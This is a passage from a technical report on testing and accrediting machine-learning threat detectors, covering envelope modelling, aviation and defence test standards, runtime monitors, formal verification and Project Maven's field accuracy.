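The functions are wide where records are close together and narrow around isolated ones, so a single stray record can't extend the envelope far. If engineers know that certain conditions are outside, the program narrows the nearby functions until those conditions score below a limit. The same data always produce the same envelope, whatever their order, so an assessor could repeat the calculation.

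The researchers tested the method on two parts of an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose true envelopes were known. They used 622,110 records for the vertical part and 385,925 for the horizontal part. More than 99% of the test points that the method placed inside the envelope belonged there. But it included only 59% of the valid test points for the vertical part and 46% for the horizontal part, because the records didn't cover large areas of the true envelopes.

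A simpler method draws the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains all the records. When the researchers removed one region from the vertical envelope, the hull still included 54.7% of the test points in that region. The new method included 4.2%, and 0.55% when it also had examples from the forbidden region.

Christensen and colleagues caution that their envelope shows where data are dense, which doesn't establish that the system is safe there. If a developer has recorded thousands of images in fog, fog will be inside the envelope even if the detector fails in it. The method also relies on distances between conditions, which make sense for altitude or temperature but not for categories such as "woodland" and "factory yard".

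For accreditation, the user should still base the required envelope on the intended use. Comparing it with the calculated envelope can then show which parts the training or test data cover. The developer would have to collect more data for the remaining parts, or the authority would have to exclude them.

### Civil aviation guidance on learned components

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the term "learning assurance" for the evidence that developers built and trained a model properly. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) asks for proof that a system performs its function safely within its declared operational domain. The proof includes robustness tests, software version control, and checks on how developers selected and labelled their data.

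*CoDANN II* (2021), a joint report by EASA and Daedalean, a company that develops machine learning for aircraft, describes a W-shaped development process. In the first half, developers set requirements, prepare data, train the model and verify the learning. In the second half, they implement the trained model for the aircraft and verify the implemented version before integrating it with other equipment.

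The second verification is necessary because the aircraft may run a different version of the network from the one the developers trained. Developers often store a network's weights with fewer digits to fit it onto a small computer. A score of 0.503 might then become 0.498 and fall below a threshold of 0.5. Testers can run both versions on the same images and investigate every answer that changes. They also need to check that the answers arrive in time on the real hardware.

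*Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, a NASA report by Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024), likewise calls for evidence of performance from the model during development, the finished model and its executable version. It also calls for evidence about the model's design and complexity and the choice of learning algorithm.

They distinguish the architecture of the network from that of the whole component, which also includes the programs that prepare the input and process the output. A new method of shrinking camera images, for example, could change the detector's answers even if every weight stayed the same. An accreditation record should therefore describe both architectures, along with settings the developers chose, such as the number of layers and training rounds. NASA's report does not specify how much evidence is enough for a given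 level of risk.

EASA is still turning its guidance into regulation. It published the second issue of its main guidance paper in March 2024 and a proposed third issue in June 2026, with comments accepted until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The proposed issue adds techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and covers operations without a human present. In November 2025 the agency proposed detailed specifications in response to the EU's AI Act, and AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026.

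EASA sets objectives for developers, but no regulatory guidelines yet specify the tools and methods for meeting them, according to Werner's *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026). A developer who used either of the two 2026 methods for modelling an envelope would therefore have to persuade the regulator that the method was suitable.

### The joint standard

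SAE International and Europe's EUROCAE are writing a joint standard for machine learning in aviation, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. Their committee began work in 2019. It aimed to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. The first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments, according to the committee's slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025).

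The draft described in the slides groups the models and the data processing needed to run them into a "machine learning constituent", which assessors treat as a single unit. A developer therefore can't get a network approved unless its image-preparation program is assessed too. Once installed, the model counts as software that is either "correct and qualified" or "incorrect and not qualified". "Correct" presumably means that the installed version meets its requirements. It can't mean free of errors, since the slides also define safety by performance thresholds and accepted errors.

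The first edition covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before use. Aviation grades software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where it has no effect on safety, and the draft excludes levels A and B. It also leaves out information security and human factors, which EUROCAE plans to address in separate reports. A weapons scanner or drone detector depends heavily on both, because opponents may attack the software and guards have to act on its alarms. The standard could guide the technical record for such a detector's model, but an accrediting authority would need other rules for the rest.

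### Monitors for a landing system

A runtime monitor warns during use that the detector's answer may be unreliable, so that a pilot or guard can take over. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested three kinds on a network that finds runways in images generated with Google Earth Studio:

- The envelope monitor compares the aircraft's position and angles with stated limits, such as a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles from the runway.
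- The training-data monitor measures properties of each image, including brightness and the amount of edges, and rejects images with extreme values compared with the training images.
- The model monitor looks at numbers inside the network and rejects a detection if they fall outside the ranges seen for correct detections in training.

The monitors watch for different problems. Fog on the camera doesn't change the aircraft's position, so the envelope monitor can't notice it.

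Before training, Dario and colleagues checked the dataset's 12,212 training images against the envelope. Only 64% met the position and angle limits, although the dataset was built for this task, and they removed the rest. They also put all images of each runway in the same subset when they divided the data, because a random split can inflate scores.

They then tested the network on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. It made an error on about a fifth of the images, under a strict rule that counted a poorly placed outline as an error. The last column below is calculated from their results.

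| Monitor | Errors that got through (share of all images) | Correct answers rejected (share of all images) | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Envelope | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Training data | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Model | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together the monitors nearly halved the number of errors that got through, but mainly by rejecting 41% of all images. Rejecting the same share at random would have reduced errors from 20.2% to about 12% of all images. A pilot could trust an answer accepted by all three monitors only slightly more than an answer from the network alone. The model monitor was the most selective, since 38% of the images it rejected contained errors.

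Dario and colleagues also added artificial fog, noise, blur and brightness to the images. In the heaviest fog, the network made errors on 29% of images. The training-data monitor reduced the errors let through to 1.2% of all images, but it rejected about 95% of the images. With a medium level of "frosted blur", the network made errors on 39% of images, and the monitor let through errors on 33% of all images. The researchers conclude that the monitors reject too many good answers for use in safety-critical systems.

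A baggage scanner with a similar rejection rate would send two bags in five to officers for a search. An authority therefore has to limit how often a monitor may reject items.

Becker, Weiss and Hübner (2026), in *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling*, built a monitor that estimates how well a detector is currently working. They ran a fixed person detector on images with 17 kinds of artificial degradation, such as noise and blur, and measured its performance at each threshold. They then trained a small second network to predict those results from the detector's internal values for a single image, with no labels for what was in the image or how it had been degraded.

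The detector could then use a different threshold for each image. This raised its average F1 score across the conditions from 0.641 to 0.660, close to the 0.662 achieved by using the correct answers to choose the best threshold for each condition. The gain is small because a lower threshold can't restore details that blur has removed. The main test used the same kinds of degradation as the monitor's training, so it is weak evidence of performance in real weather. If a threshold can change during use, the authority has to accredit the rule for changing it, and developers have to retrain the monitor whenever they retrain the detector.

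### What formal verification proves

Formal verification proves mathematically that a network has a stated property for every input in a defined set, including inputs that nobody has tested. Agogino and colleagues list formal methods among the kinds of evidence for certification.

Suppose a very small detector takes two readings, *a* and *b*, and sounds an alarm if 2*a* − *b* is at least 0.5. With *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.2 the result is 0.8, so it sounds. If noise can change each reading by up to 0.1, the lowest possible result is

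2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5.

The alarm therefore sounds for every reading within those limits. If the noise could reach 0.12, the lowest result would be 0.44, and the engineer would have found a case where the alarm fails.

A program can carry such ranges through the layers of a larger network. The ranges usually grow wider than the values that can occur, because the program treats related numbers as if they could vary independently. As a result, the program may fail to prove a property that is true. Exact methods avoid this by considering the active and inactive cases of each unit separately, but *n* units can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of these cases. This helps explain why the National Academies found in 2025 that proofs did not scale to large networks.

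For image detectors, engineers usually try to prove that the answer stays the same if no pixel changes by more than a small amount. A black-and-white photograph of a person on the track might have a million pixels, each with 256 possible levels of brightness. If each pixel may change by up to two levels in either direction, the proof must cover as many as 5 to the power of 1,000,000 images, all of which would look the same to a human. Real fog can change most of the pixels by dozens of levels, so the proof would not cover many images of the same person in fog. It probably would not cover an image of the person after one step to the left either.

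Allowing larger changes does not solve the problem. If every pixel could change by 50 levels, the set might include images in which a person in a grey coat disappears against the stones. A good detector should not give the same answer for those images, so the property would be false.

Engineers could instead describe fog with a formula and prove that the detector still finds the person at every fog density up to some limit. That proof would apply only to one photograph, with fog as the formula describes it. A proof for all weather would need a mathematical definition of every image that shows a person on a track, in any weather and from any angle, and nobody has one.

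Proofs can cover much more of the envelope when a network has only a few numerical inputs. For instance, if a collision-avoidance network takes distances, speeds and headings, engineers can state the full range of each input and try to prove that the network never advises a climb towards an aircraft directly above.

A proof that a network's answer is stable does not show that the answer is correct. A network that always reports a clear track gives the same answer for every image, so it would pass any test of stability. The record of a proof should therefore state the property proved and the exact set of inputs covered. It should also identify the version of the network, because a proof for the trained weights may no longer hold after developers round them to fit the train's computer.

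## US and British defence rules for testing AI-enabled systems

The joint aviation standard is still a draft, but the US and British defence ministries have had written rules for testing AI since late 2024. The US rules mainly cover how testers gather evidence, while the British rules focus more on who may accept the remaining risk.

### The US manual for operational tests

In an operational test, ordinary military users try out a system under realistic conditions. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out how to run these tests on systems that contain AI. It focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, as most threat detectors do. It does not apply to generative AI or reinforcement learning, because the department considered test procedures for them immature.

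That exclusion matters more now than it did in 2024. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Claude, Anthropic's generative model, to help produce and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 campaign against Iran. The manual would cover a supervised image detector in the same targeting system, but it would not cover Claude.

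Under the manual, developers share their test set with the government's testers so that both can measure the finished model in the same way. The testers also have an independent test set that developers never see. It must represent real operations and include both familiar and unfamiliar cases, and it should grow over time.

No example in the independent set may appear in the other sets, but near-duplicates could, such as a radar image of the same truck taken a second later. The testers' plans must describe how the sets differ in origin and in the conditions they cover, which should at least make such overlaps easier to notice.

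Testers need the developer's records to make that comparison. The programme manager must give them access to the training data and the model's technical specifications, and test organisations help write the contract so that the government can also obtain the trained weights. The overall test strategy must include two short documents:

- A data card explains how developers collected, labelled and used a dataset.
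- A model card gives the model's intended uses, limitations and measured performance.

Testers must also define the "operational space", the manual's term for the operational envelope, and explain why the evidence supports the system's performance across all of it. One suggested measure of a test's adequacy is whether the data contain the combinations of conditions that occur in real use. This closely resembles the coverage calculations for railway detectors.

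Other tests examine deliberate attacks on the model, the effects of compressing it for smaller hardware, and whether users can tell when the model is outside its operating envelope. Training twice on the same data can produce different models, so testers also have to account for that variation. Once the system is in service, its managers need to watch for changes in the data, having decided in advance which changes will trigger new tests.

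The manual sets no minimum detection rate, number of trials or confidence level. That is reasonable for rules that cover very different systems, but two programmes could both comply with evidence of very different strength. The process ends in a test report, and the manual requires formal accreditation for simulations used in the test but not for the detector.

### The developmental testing guidebook

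Developmental tests take place earlier, while engineers can still change the design. The Department of Defense's February 2025 guidebook, the source of the chemical detector example, covers tests of the dataset, the model trained on it and the complete system. It sets out separate verification and validation roles for key features of the data.

For models, it warns that testers can't safely generalise from a few results, partly because developers often change the system between tests. It therefore recommends involving testers from the start. For example, if a draft requirement called for a detector to find every missile launch, a tester could point out early that it was untestable.

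The guidebook also recommends formal methods as a supplement to physical tests. In a missile warning system, as in trains and aircraft, formal methods would suit software that works on a few numbers, such as a tracked object's speed and heading, better than a neural network that classifies images.

The guidebook is guidance, so programmes don't have to follow it. Its publishers called it an initial release and left fuller coverage of accrediting data and models to later editions.

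### Core rules and supplementary guidance

Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, examined whether the rules give officials clear enough instructions for buying AI. They invented two examples, an AI system that recommends targets from images, radar and intercepted signals, and a conventional program that plans flights. They followed both through the planning stage of the US defence department's standard process for buying software, and rated the guidance on five concerns as explicit, partial or absent.

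For the targeting system, only the guidance on testing was explicit, and only with supplementary documents from the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office included. The core instructions require a test strategy but are less specific about acceptance criteria for a model with variable behaviour and how to measure its performance across the operational envelope. An office that relied on the core instructions alone might plan tests suited to conventional software, with one correct output for each input. The core instructions were generally sufficient for the flight planner, so the gap was specific to AI.

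Guidance on data, cybersecurity, later updates and human oversight was incomplete. For example, the rules did not clearly require a record linking each release to its training data, weights and software. Without one, managers might be unable to tell whether a detector failed in use because of a software fault or corrupted data.

These ratings are one analyst's judgements about documents, not observations of real programmes. Lugo and Davis's table of the main documents, compiled in November 2025, also omits DoD Manual 5000.101, which requires some of the records they found missing. They may have had a reason to leave it out, but a programme office could overlook it too.

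### Missile warning and simulated threats

Missile warning satellites detect the heat of a missile's exhaust, and radars track the missile in flight. Software then determines whether the signals come from a threat. Testers can record their own country's test launches and some launches by others, but they can't stage a realistic attack with an opponent's newest missiles. Most of the test evidence therefore has to come from simulated threats.

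The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.102* (2024) applies to simulations whose results replace live data in an operational test. It uses the accreditation procedure that the armed forces developed for simulations in the 1990s. The organisation running the test is the accreditation authority and must set its acceptance criteria at the beginning, including how much uncertainty it will accept. Validators compare the simulation with live data from matching conditions, and may not use data used to build the simulation.

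Accreditation covers only the part of the operational envelope where validators have done this work. Where live data are missing, validators can sometimes extrapolate from physical laws if they understand the limitations and estimate the uncertainty. For instance, they can use physics to predict how bright a missile's exhaust will look from a greater distance, but not how a neural network will classify it. In some cases, a lack of live data may prevent accreditation.

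The manual distinguishes random error from systematic error. Only random error shrinks as testers collect more samples. Suppose a detector finds 9,900 of 10,000 simulated launches and all 20 launches in a set of live recordings. The 95% confidence interval for its detection rate in the simulation is about 98.8% to 99.2%. If the live launches are independent and representative, testers can be 95% confident only that the real detection rate is at least 86%.

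The real rate could therefore be about 13 percentage points below the simulated one. Testing 49 live launches without a miss would raise the lower bound to 94%, but another million simulated launches would not narrow the gap. Combining the original results into 9,920 detections out of 10,020 would hide this gap, so a test report should give the simulated and live results separately.

Testers can learn more from the live launches by simulating each one and comparing the detector's scores on the simulation and the real recording. Suppose the alarm threshold is 0.5, and the scores average 0.95 on the simulations and 0.65 on the recordings. The detector might find every launch in both sets, but its scores on the recordings exceed the threshold by only a third as much on average. Small changes in conditions could then cause misses that the simulations would not predict.

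The two US manuals also leave a gap when developers train a detector on simulated data. They allow the independent test set to be entirely synthetic, provided that none of its examples appear in the other sets. New examples from the same simulator would meet this rule, even though they would repeat the simulator's mistakes. Examples from a separately developed simulator would make a better test, although the two simulators could still share mistaken assumptions about an opponent's missile.

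### The September 2026 search for missile-warning AI

In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the US military, asked companies for AI to sort space and missile threats. Peck (2026) reports in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* that the software would combine satellite images, radar, video and intelligence reports. The unit wanted results within five seconds of receiving the data, and preferably within two.

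According to the request, existing tools struggle to distinguish objects that are close together and to keep their threat models current. If testers simulate attacks with the same outdated threat models, a detector could score well in the tests but fail against newer missiles.

The software's alerts could go to an analyst who makes the decision, to a person supervising an automated process, or directly to an automated system. Each arrangement is a separate intended use and would need its own accreditation decision. An analyst might dismiss a false alarm that would trigger a response from an automated system.

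Each alert would also carry a confidence score. Suppose half the cases in a test are threats, and 90% of the alerts with a score of 0.9 are correct. If only one signal in 10,000 is a threat in ordinary use, and nothing else changes, fewer than one in 1,000 of those alerts will be correct. Testers therefore need to check the scores on data with a realistic share of threats, or adjust the scores for the difference.

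The missile-warning programme requires companies to show "significant" improvements in speed and accuracy over existing systems. It could avoid a dispute over that word, like the one about the radiation portals, by setting separate limits before testing begins for missed threats, false alarms and delay.

### Britain's JSP 936

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024) covers a wider range of AI than the US manual. It applies to image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models, but not to ordinary search engines or low-risk uses of office software.

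Each main defence organisation must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who ensures that its projects have suitable checks and clear lines of responsibility. When a project passes from developers to users, the officer in the receiving organisation must understand and accept the risk of using it. Critical risks need approval from the ministry's second permanent secretary (a senior civil servant) or, in exceptional cases, from ministers. Major risks go to a body that oversees defence as a whole, while individual organisations handle moderate and minor ones.

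These ratings measure the risk that remains if the safeguards work as intended. If a missile-warning team relies on an analyst to reject false alarms, this safeguard could lower the risk rating and allow a less senior body to approve the system. But the safeguard may hardly work if the analyst has only two seconds to decide, so the approving body needs test results for the analyst and the detector together.

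JSP 936 uses "must" for compulsory requirements and "should" for recommended practice. The compulsory evidence includes:

- performance targets for the stated operating conditions, demonstrated with a level of confidence that matches the risk of failure
- tests across the operational design domain, including its boundaries and realistic edge cases
- safe behaviour when inputs fall outside that domain
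- a record of the data's provenance, from collection to use in the model
- an analysis of reasonable failure modes, with any that designers can't prevent reported to the risk owner
- tests of both old and new behaviour after each update

Like the US manual, JSP 936 leaves the numerical targets to each project. The two countries also use different names for their datasets, which could cause confusion if they shared test results:

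| Purpose | US name | British name |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting the model's weights | Training data | Training data |
| Tuning the model or deciding when to stop training | Validation data | Test data |
| Measuring the finished model with data that developers can see | Test data | No separate name |
| Checking the model independently of its developers | Independent test data | Verification data |

JSP 936 recommends, but does not require, that British testers collect verification data separately from the training data where possible. This protects better against near-duplicates than the US ban on shared examples. JSP 936 also advises developers to validate synthetic data from the AI's perspective, because a model may rely on features that humans don't notice. A simulated missile that looks realistic to an analyst could still be poor test data for a neural network.

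The ministry calls JSP 936 an "aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools were still in development. Projects that can't meet a requirement may depart from it if they assess and manage the extra risk. A 2026 report by Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow identified eight areas of difficulty in applying JSP 936, including judging whether evidence is adequate, according to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*.

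Some of that support has since appeared. Burges Salmon, a law firm, describes a Defence AI Centre handbook that gives suppliers an idea of the evidence the ministry expects. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) argues that the ministry also needs more expertise as a buyer and contracts that suit AI. Version 1.1 of JSP 936, from November 2024, appears to be the latest, although the ministry promised a review at least every two years.

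### The dispute over speed and staff

Congress created the Pentagon's operational test office in 1983, and the Senate confirms its director (MeriTalk, *DoD Downsizing Operational Test and Evaluation Office*). In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader (Military Times, *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader*, 2025).

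In the Department of Defense memorandum *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), Hegseth said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work that slowed the delivery of weapons. Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025) reported that he expected to save $300 million a year. DefenseScoop reported that he ordered the office to eliminate functions that were redundant or not required by statute.

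GAO later found that the changes had reduced the office's capacity to oversee testing of 173 weapon systems. With 46 people, it would have nearly four systems per person, even if everyone worked on oversight full time. The cuts included many of the civilian specialists who assessed individual programmes. The new AI requirements had increased the office's workload shortly before the cuts, because checking a learned detector's training data and test plan takes specialist work.

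The department went further in January 2026 with its AI Acceleration Strategy. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the strategy created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive non-statutory requirements for testing, contracts and hiring. It also required the department to adopt the most advanced AI models within 30 days of their release.

There is a good case for removing some requirements. Slow approval can keep an old detector in use after a better one is ready, as it did with airport scanners, and a malware detector may be out of date before a long test ends. Kane and Chaudhry agree that removing many barriers was long overdue, but they object that the department has not built enough capacity to evaluate the systems it is adopting. If operators don't know how a model fails, they may trust it too much or stop using it.

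A simple example shows how the value of testing depends on its speed. Suppose the current detector finds 85% of threats. A replacement would find 95% if it works as expected, but only 70% if it has an undiscovered fault. Managers can install it immediately or keep the old detector while they run a test that reveals any fault. Over a year of evenly spread threats, installing it immediately gives a higher expected detection rate only if the chance that it works exceeds:

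| Length of the test | Break-even chance that the replacement works |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 95% |
| 3 months | 86% |
| 6 months | 75% |
| 12 months | 60% |

A year-long test is therefore hard to justify if the replacement will probably work, but a one-month test is worth running unless managers are almost certain that it will. The example assumes that nobody would discover the fault during use. It also ignores false alarms and opponents who might find and exploit the fault, which would strengthen the case for testing.

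Both sides could therefore gain from faster tests. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) proposes linking each claim about a system to its supporting evidence, from data provenance to cybersecurity tests. After an update, testers could identify the affected claims and repeat the tests that support them first. For a retrained neural network, however, they would still have to recheck performance across its whole operating envelope.

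### Statutory and waivable duties

The US manuals cite several sections of Title 10 of the US Code, which governs the armed forces. When the manuals appeared, the law generally barred a major weapons programme from moving beyond low-rate production until it had completed an operational test. The test office's director had to approve the test plan and report on the results. If a report is classified or otherwise restricted, the director must also produce an unclassified version for Congress, according to a letter from Senator Warren's office (2026).

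Most of the requirements specific to AI come from department policy instead:

| Requirement | Basis | How officials can depart from it |
|---|---|---|
| Operational test of a major US weapons programme | Statute | Only as the law allows |
| Unclassified report to Congress | Statute | Only as the law allows |
| Independent test set, data card and model card | DoD Manual 5000.101 | The test director can approve exceptions for programmes under the office's oversight, and the board can waive non-statutory requirements |
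| Accreditation of a simulation before the runs that count as evidence | DoD Manual 5000.102 | The test director can grant a waiver for programmes under the office's oversight, and the board can waive non-statutory requirements |
| Advice in the developmental testing guidebook | Guidance | No waiver needed |
| Compulsory evidence in JSP 936 | British ministry policy | Projects can adapt it after a risk assessment |

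The two US manuals may no longer apply in their 2024 form. Both were in circulation in April 2025, before the staff cuts and the creation of the board. Even if neither has changed, a waiver could exempt a programme from parts of them.

The statutory operational test might also come too late for a system like the missile-warning software. If the department began using it as a prototype outside a major weapons programme, the independent test set and the accreditation of simulated missiles could be required only by rules that officials can waive.

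## Military imagery models: field accuracy and the US accreditation scheme

US and British defence rules call for evidence from across the range of conditions in which a detector is meant to operate. Military imagery models, which search satellite pictures and drone video for vehicles, missiles, ships and people, have often performed poorly in conditions their training data did not cover. The public evidence is mostly officials' remarks and journalists' interviews, because armed forces rarely release test reports.

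### The Air Force model of 2021

In December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first processed one sensor's oblique view of a single surface-to-surface missile. It then received data from another sensor, used to look for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the program was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time" on the new data, although its confidence was still 90%.

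The 90% figure was the program's own estimate of its accuracy, although the case is sometimes remembered as a fall in accuracy from 90% to 25%. Defense One reports that the program did well in the original conditions but gives no score for them. Military Times later wrote that the model scored 25% "in real conditions", but Simpson described only a change of test data.

The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so readers can't tell from the published account which change lowered accuracy. With two settings for each, there are eight combinations. Testing all eight would show the effect of each change and whether two changes together lowered accuracy by more than the sum of their separate effects.

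Simpson blamed the training data rather than the algorithm. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy pilot, says such models are brittle because their training sets have too many images from one viewpoint and too few from others. Carmakers can fix this by photographing more pedestrians, but an air force can't easily do the same with Russian or Chinese missiles.

A model's high confidence on unfamiliar images is less surprising given how networks commonly calculate it. The network produces a raw score for each possible answer and converts the scores to percentages. With two answers, "missile" and "no missile", and raw scores *a* and *b*, the confidence in "missile" is

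*eᵃ* / (*eᵃ* + *eᵇ*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(*b* − *a*)).

Scores of 3.2 and 1.0 give a confidence of 90%, and so do scores of −4.0 and −6.2, because the formula uses only the difference between the two scores. It does not measure whether the image resembles the training data, so an analyst who reviewed only the low-confidence answers could miss most of the errors.

This was one experimental program five years ago, and the Air Force did not publish the number of trials or the type of model. Project Maven provides more evidence, from models that US forces used in several theatres.

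### Project Maven's field results

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video, which it was collecting faster than analysts could watch. The project later added satellite images and Maven Smart System, a display built by Palantir that combines detections with other intelligence. Every US combatant command now uses the system, according to The Wire China, which interviewed the journalist Katrina Manson in June 2026 about her book *Project Maven*.

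| Where and when | Published result |
|---|---|
| First combat trials | About 80% accuracy after a week |
| Somalia, from 2017 | More than half of detections wrong |
| Afghanistan | 70% success |
| Philippines | 30% or lower |
| Ukraine, early 2022 | 10% to 30% before retraining |
| Tanks, reported February 2024 | About 60% (soldiers: 84%) |
| Tanks in snow, same report | About 30% |

The first figure comes from Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, and the second from Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book. The two figures may not contradict each other. If an area held 100 vehicles and a model found 80 of them but also marked 100 rocks and bushes as vehicles, it would have found 80% of the vehicles, yet 56% of its detections would be wrong. "Accuracy" could mean either figure, and most published Maven results don't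 define it.

Another review, *Point, click, destroy* (2026), gives the figures for Afghanistan and the Philippines. People walked across dusty yellow ground in Afghanistan and in front of green jungle in the Philippines. Manson told The Wire China that the objects differed too, so the background may not explain the whole fall in accuracy.

In Ukraine the models recognised tanks poorly and could not detect whether a tank had lost its turret, which analysts needed to know to assess damage. They also failed in snow. The Maven team collected new satellite images, including pictures of the Russian column on the road to Kyiv, and had its suppliers retrain the models. Detection scores then began to recover. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) describes the team asking for better algorithms overnight.

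Bloomberg published the 2024 figures, and York (2024) repeated them that April in *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields*. The figures include no human score for snow. Soldiers may also find tanks harder to see in snow, so the winter gap between human and model could be wider or narrower than the overall 24 points.

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and other imagery for the US government, took over Maven's imagery work in January 2023. Its *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* presents a more favourable picture. It lists among Maven's successes improving models "to meet or exceed human" performance at detecting, classifying and tracking objects, but gives no figures. That could be true of some tasks. On one video from before a planned drone strike, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd, and Maven took less than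 a second. But Manson reports that the team had no baseline for human accuracy and found the comparison hard to make.

*Point, click, destroy* reports that Maven still produced ten incorrect detections per square kilometre long after its deployment in Ukraine. At that rate, a search of 1,000 square kilometres would give 10,000 false detections. If the area held 100 tanks and the model found 60, about one detection in 170 would be a tank. An analyst who spent ten seconds on each detection would need 28 hours to check them all. Operators presumably filter the detections first, for example by looking only near roads or where another sensor has picked something up, and an accreditation would have to cover that filter too.

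No newer accuracy percentage appears to be public. In 2023 the military began collecting images of Chinese ships on a large scale, and by 2025 it could show the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff a model that sometimes recognised a Chinese destroyer. Manson said in June 2026 that accuracy was still "not where anyone would want it to be". On boats with a single camera, a drop of sea spray on the lens could interrupt tracking.

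Most of these figures trace back to Manson's reporting, so they don't independently confirm one another. They also describe different models, objects and years. The drop in accuracy from one theatre to the next is much better supported than any single percentage.

### What to record about each image

The data provenance record for an imagery model has to be detailed enough for an assessor to compare the training images with the place where the model is meant to be used.

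| Subject | What to record | Failure it could help predict |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Satellite, aircraft or boat; camera or radar; ground distance per pixel; later processing | A model for one sensor fails on another |
| Angle | Direction and steepness of the view | Missiles seen from overhead look unfamiliar |
| Place | Coordinates, type of ground and number of separate sites | A desert model fails in jungle |
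| Time | Date, hour, snow, leaves and cloud | A summer model fails in winter |
| Target | Version, damage, camouflage and grouping | A tank without a turret goes unrecognised |
| Labelling | Who labelled it, their instructions and how often labellers disagreed | The model repeats the labellers' mistakes |
| Synthetic images | The real data, shape models and software behind them | The model learns the simulator's errors |
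| Reuse | Every model that the image has helped to train, tune or test | A test score is too high |

"Satellite image" is too vague an entry for the sensor. NGA's unclassified store alone holds 1.4 million images from several sources, including Capella, ICEYE, BlackSky and Planet (NGA, 2025), some of whose satellites carry radar and others cameras. Pixel size matters even between two cameras. A seven-metre tank is 14 pixels long when each pixel covers half a metre of ground, but only two or three pixels long at three metres per pixel.

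If a model has to work in different places, the number of separate sites in its training data matters as much as the number of images. *Point, click, destroy* says that one algorithm may need 10,000 labelled images. Ten thousand frames from a single drone flight over one village would meet that number but teach the model very little about other villages, and a test set drawn from the same flight would not reveal this.

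Civilian models show the same weakness. R&D World describes one whose recall, the share of real objects it found, fell from 85% in ordinary testing to 14% on data from outside the original sample. Its precision, the share of its detections that were correct, fell only from 94% to 80%. An analyst checking those detections might not have suspected that the model was missing about six in every seven objects.

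### Labels

Maven's first labellers were volunteers from the armed services. Their work was inconsistent, and some became so frustrated that they wrote expletives on the images. The project then tried several companies, with mixed success. NGA has since planned a seven-year labelling contract worth $708 million, according to Defense Daily's *NGA Releases RFP For $708 Million Data Labeling Effort*.

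Mistakes in test labels can make a good model look worse than a bad one. Suppose 1,000 vehicles appear in the test images but the labellers mark only 900. A model that finds all 1,000 will seem to have raised 100 false alarms, while a model that misses the same 100 as the labellers will get a perfect score.

Assessors can estimate how many objects the labellers missed by having two people label the same images separately. Say the first marks 90 vehicles, the second marks 80, and 72 are on both lists. The second person found 72 of the first person's 90, or 80%. If that person found 80% of all the vehicles, there must be about

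80 / 0.8 = 100 vehicles.

Together the two marked 90 + 80 − 72 = 98 vehicles, so they probably missed about two. The estimate assumes their mistakes are independent. In practice both will tend to miss the same half-hidden vehicles, so the true number missed will be higher. The record should keep both sets of labels, because this calculation can't be done from a merged list.

### Synthetic images

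Developers who lack overhead photographs of a missile can generate synthetic images instead. They might build a three-dimensional model of the missile from existing pictures, then have a program draw it from new angles, on different ground and in different light. NGA says it is exploring synthetic data for both training and labelling. In the Air Force case, synthetic images could have supplied the missing angle.

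Synthetic images could also have given false reassurance. Ten thousand images rendered from one model of a missile still show only one missile design, and if the modeller guessed the shape of its upper surface, every image includes that guess. The images also have to reproduce the sensor's particular blur and noise.

The provenance record should link each synthetic image to the real images used to make it. Otherwise a photograph could be in the test set while altered copies of it were in the training set, and a check for exact duplicates would miss them. Assessors would also want to compare the same model's test scores on real photographs when trained with and without the synthetic images. If even a few dozen real overhead photographs existed, they would be worth keeping for this test rather than training on them.

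### Reused data and inherited models

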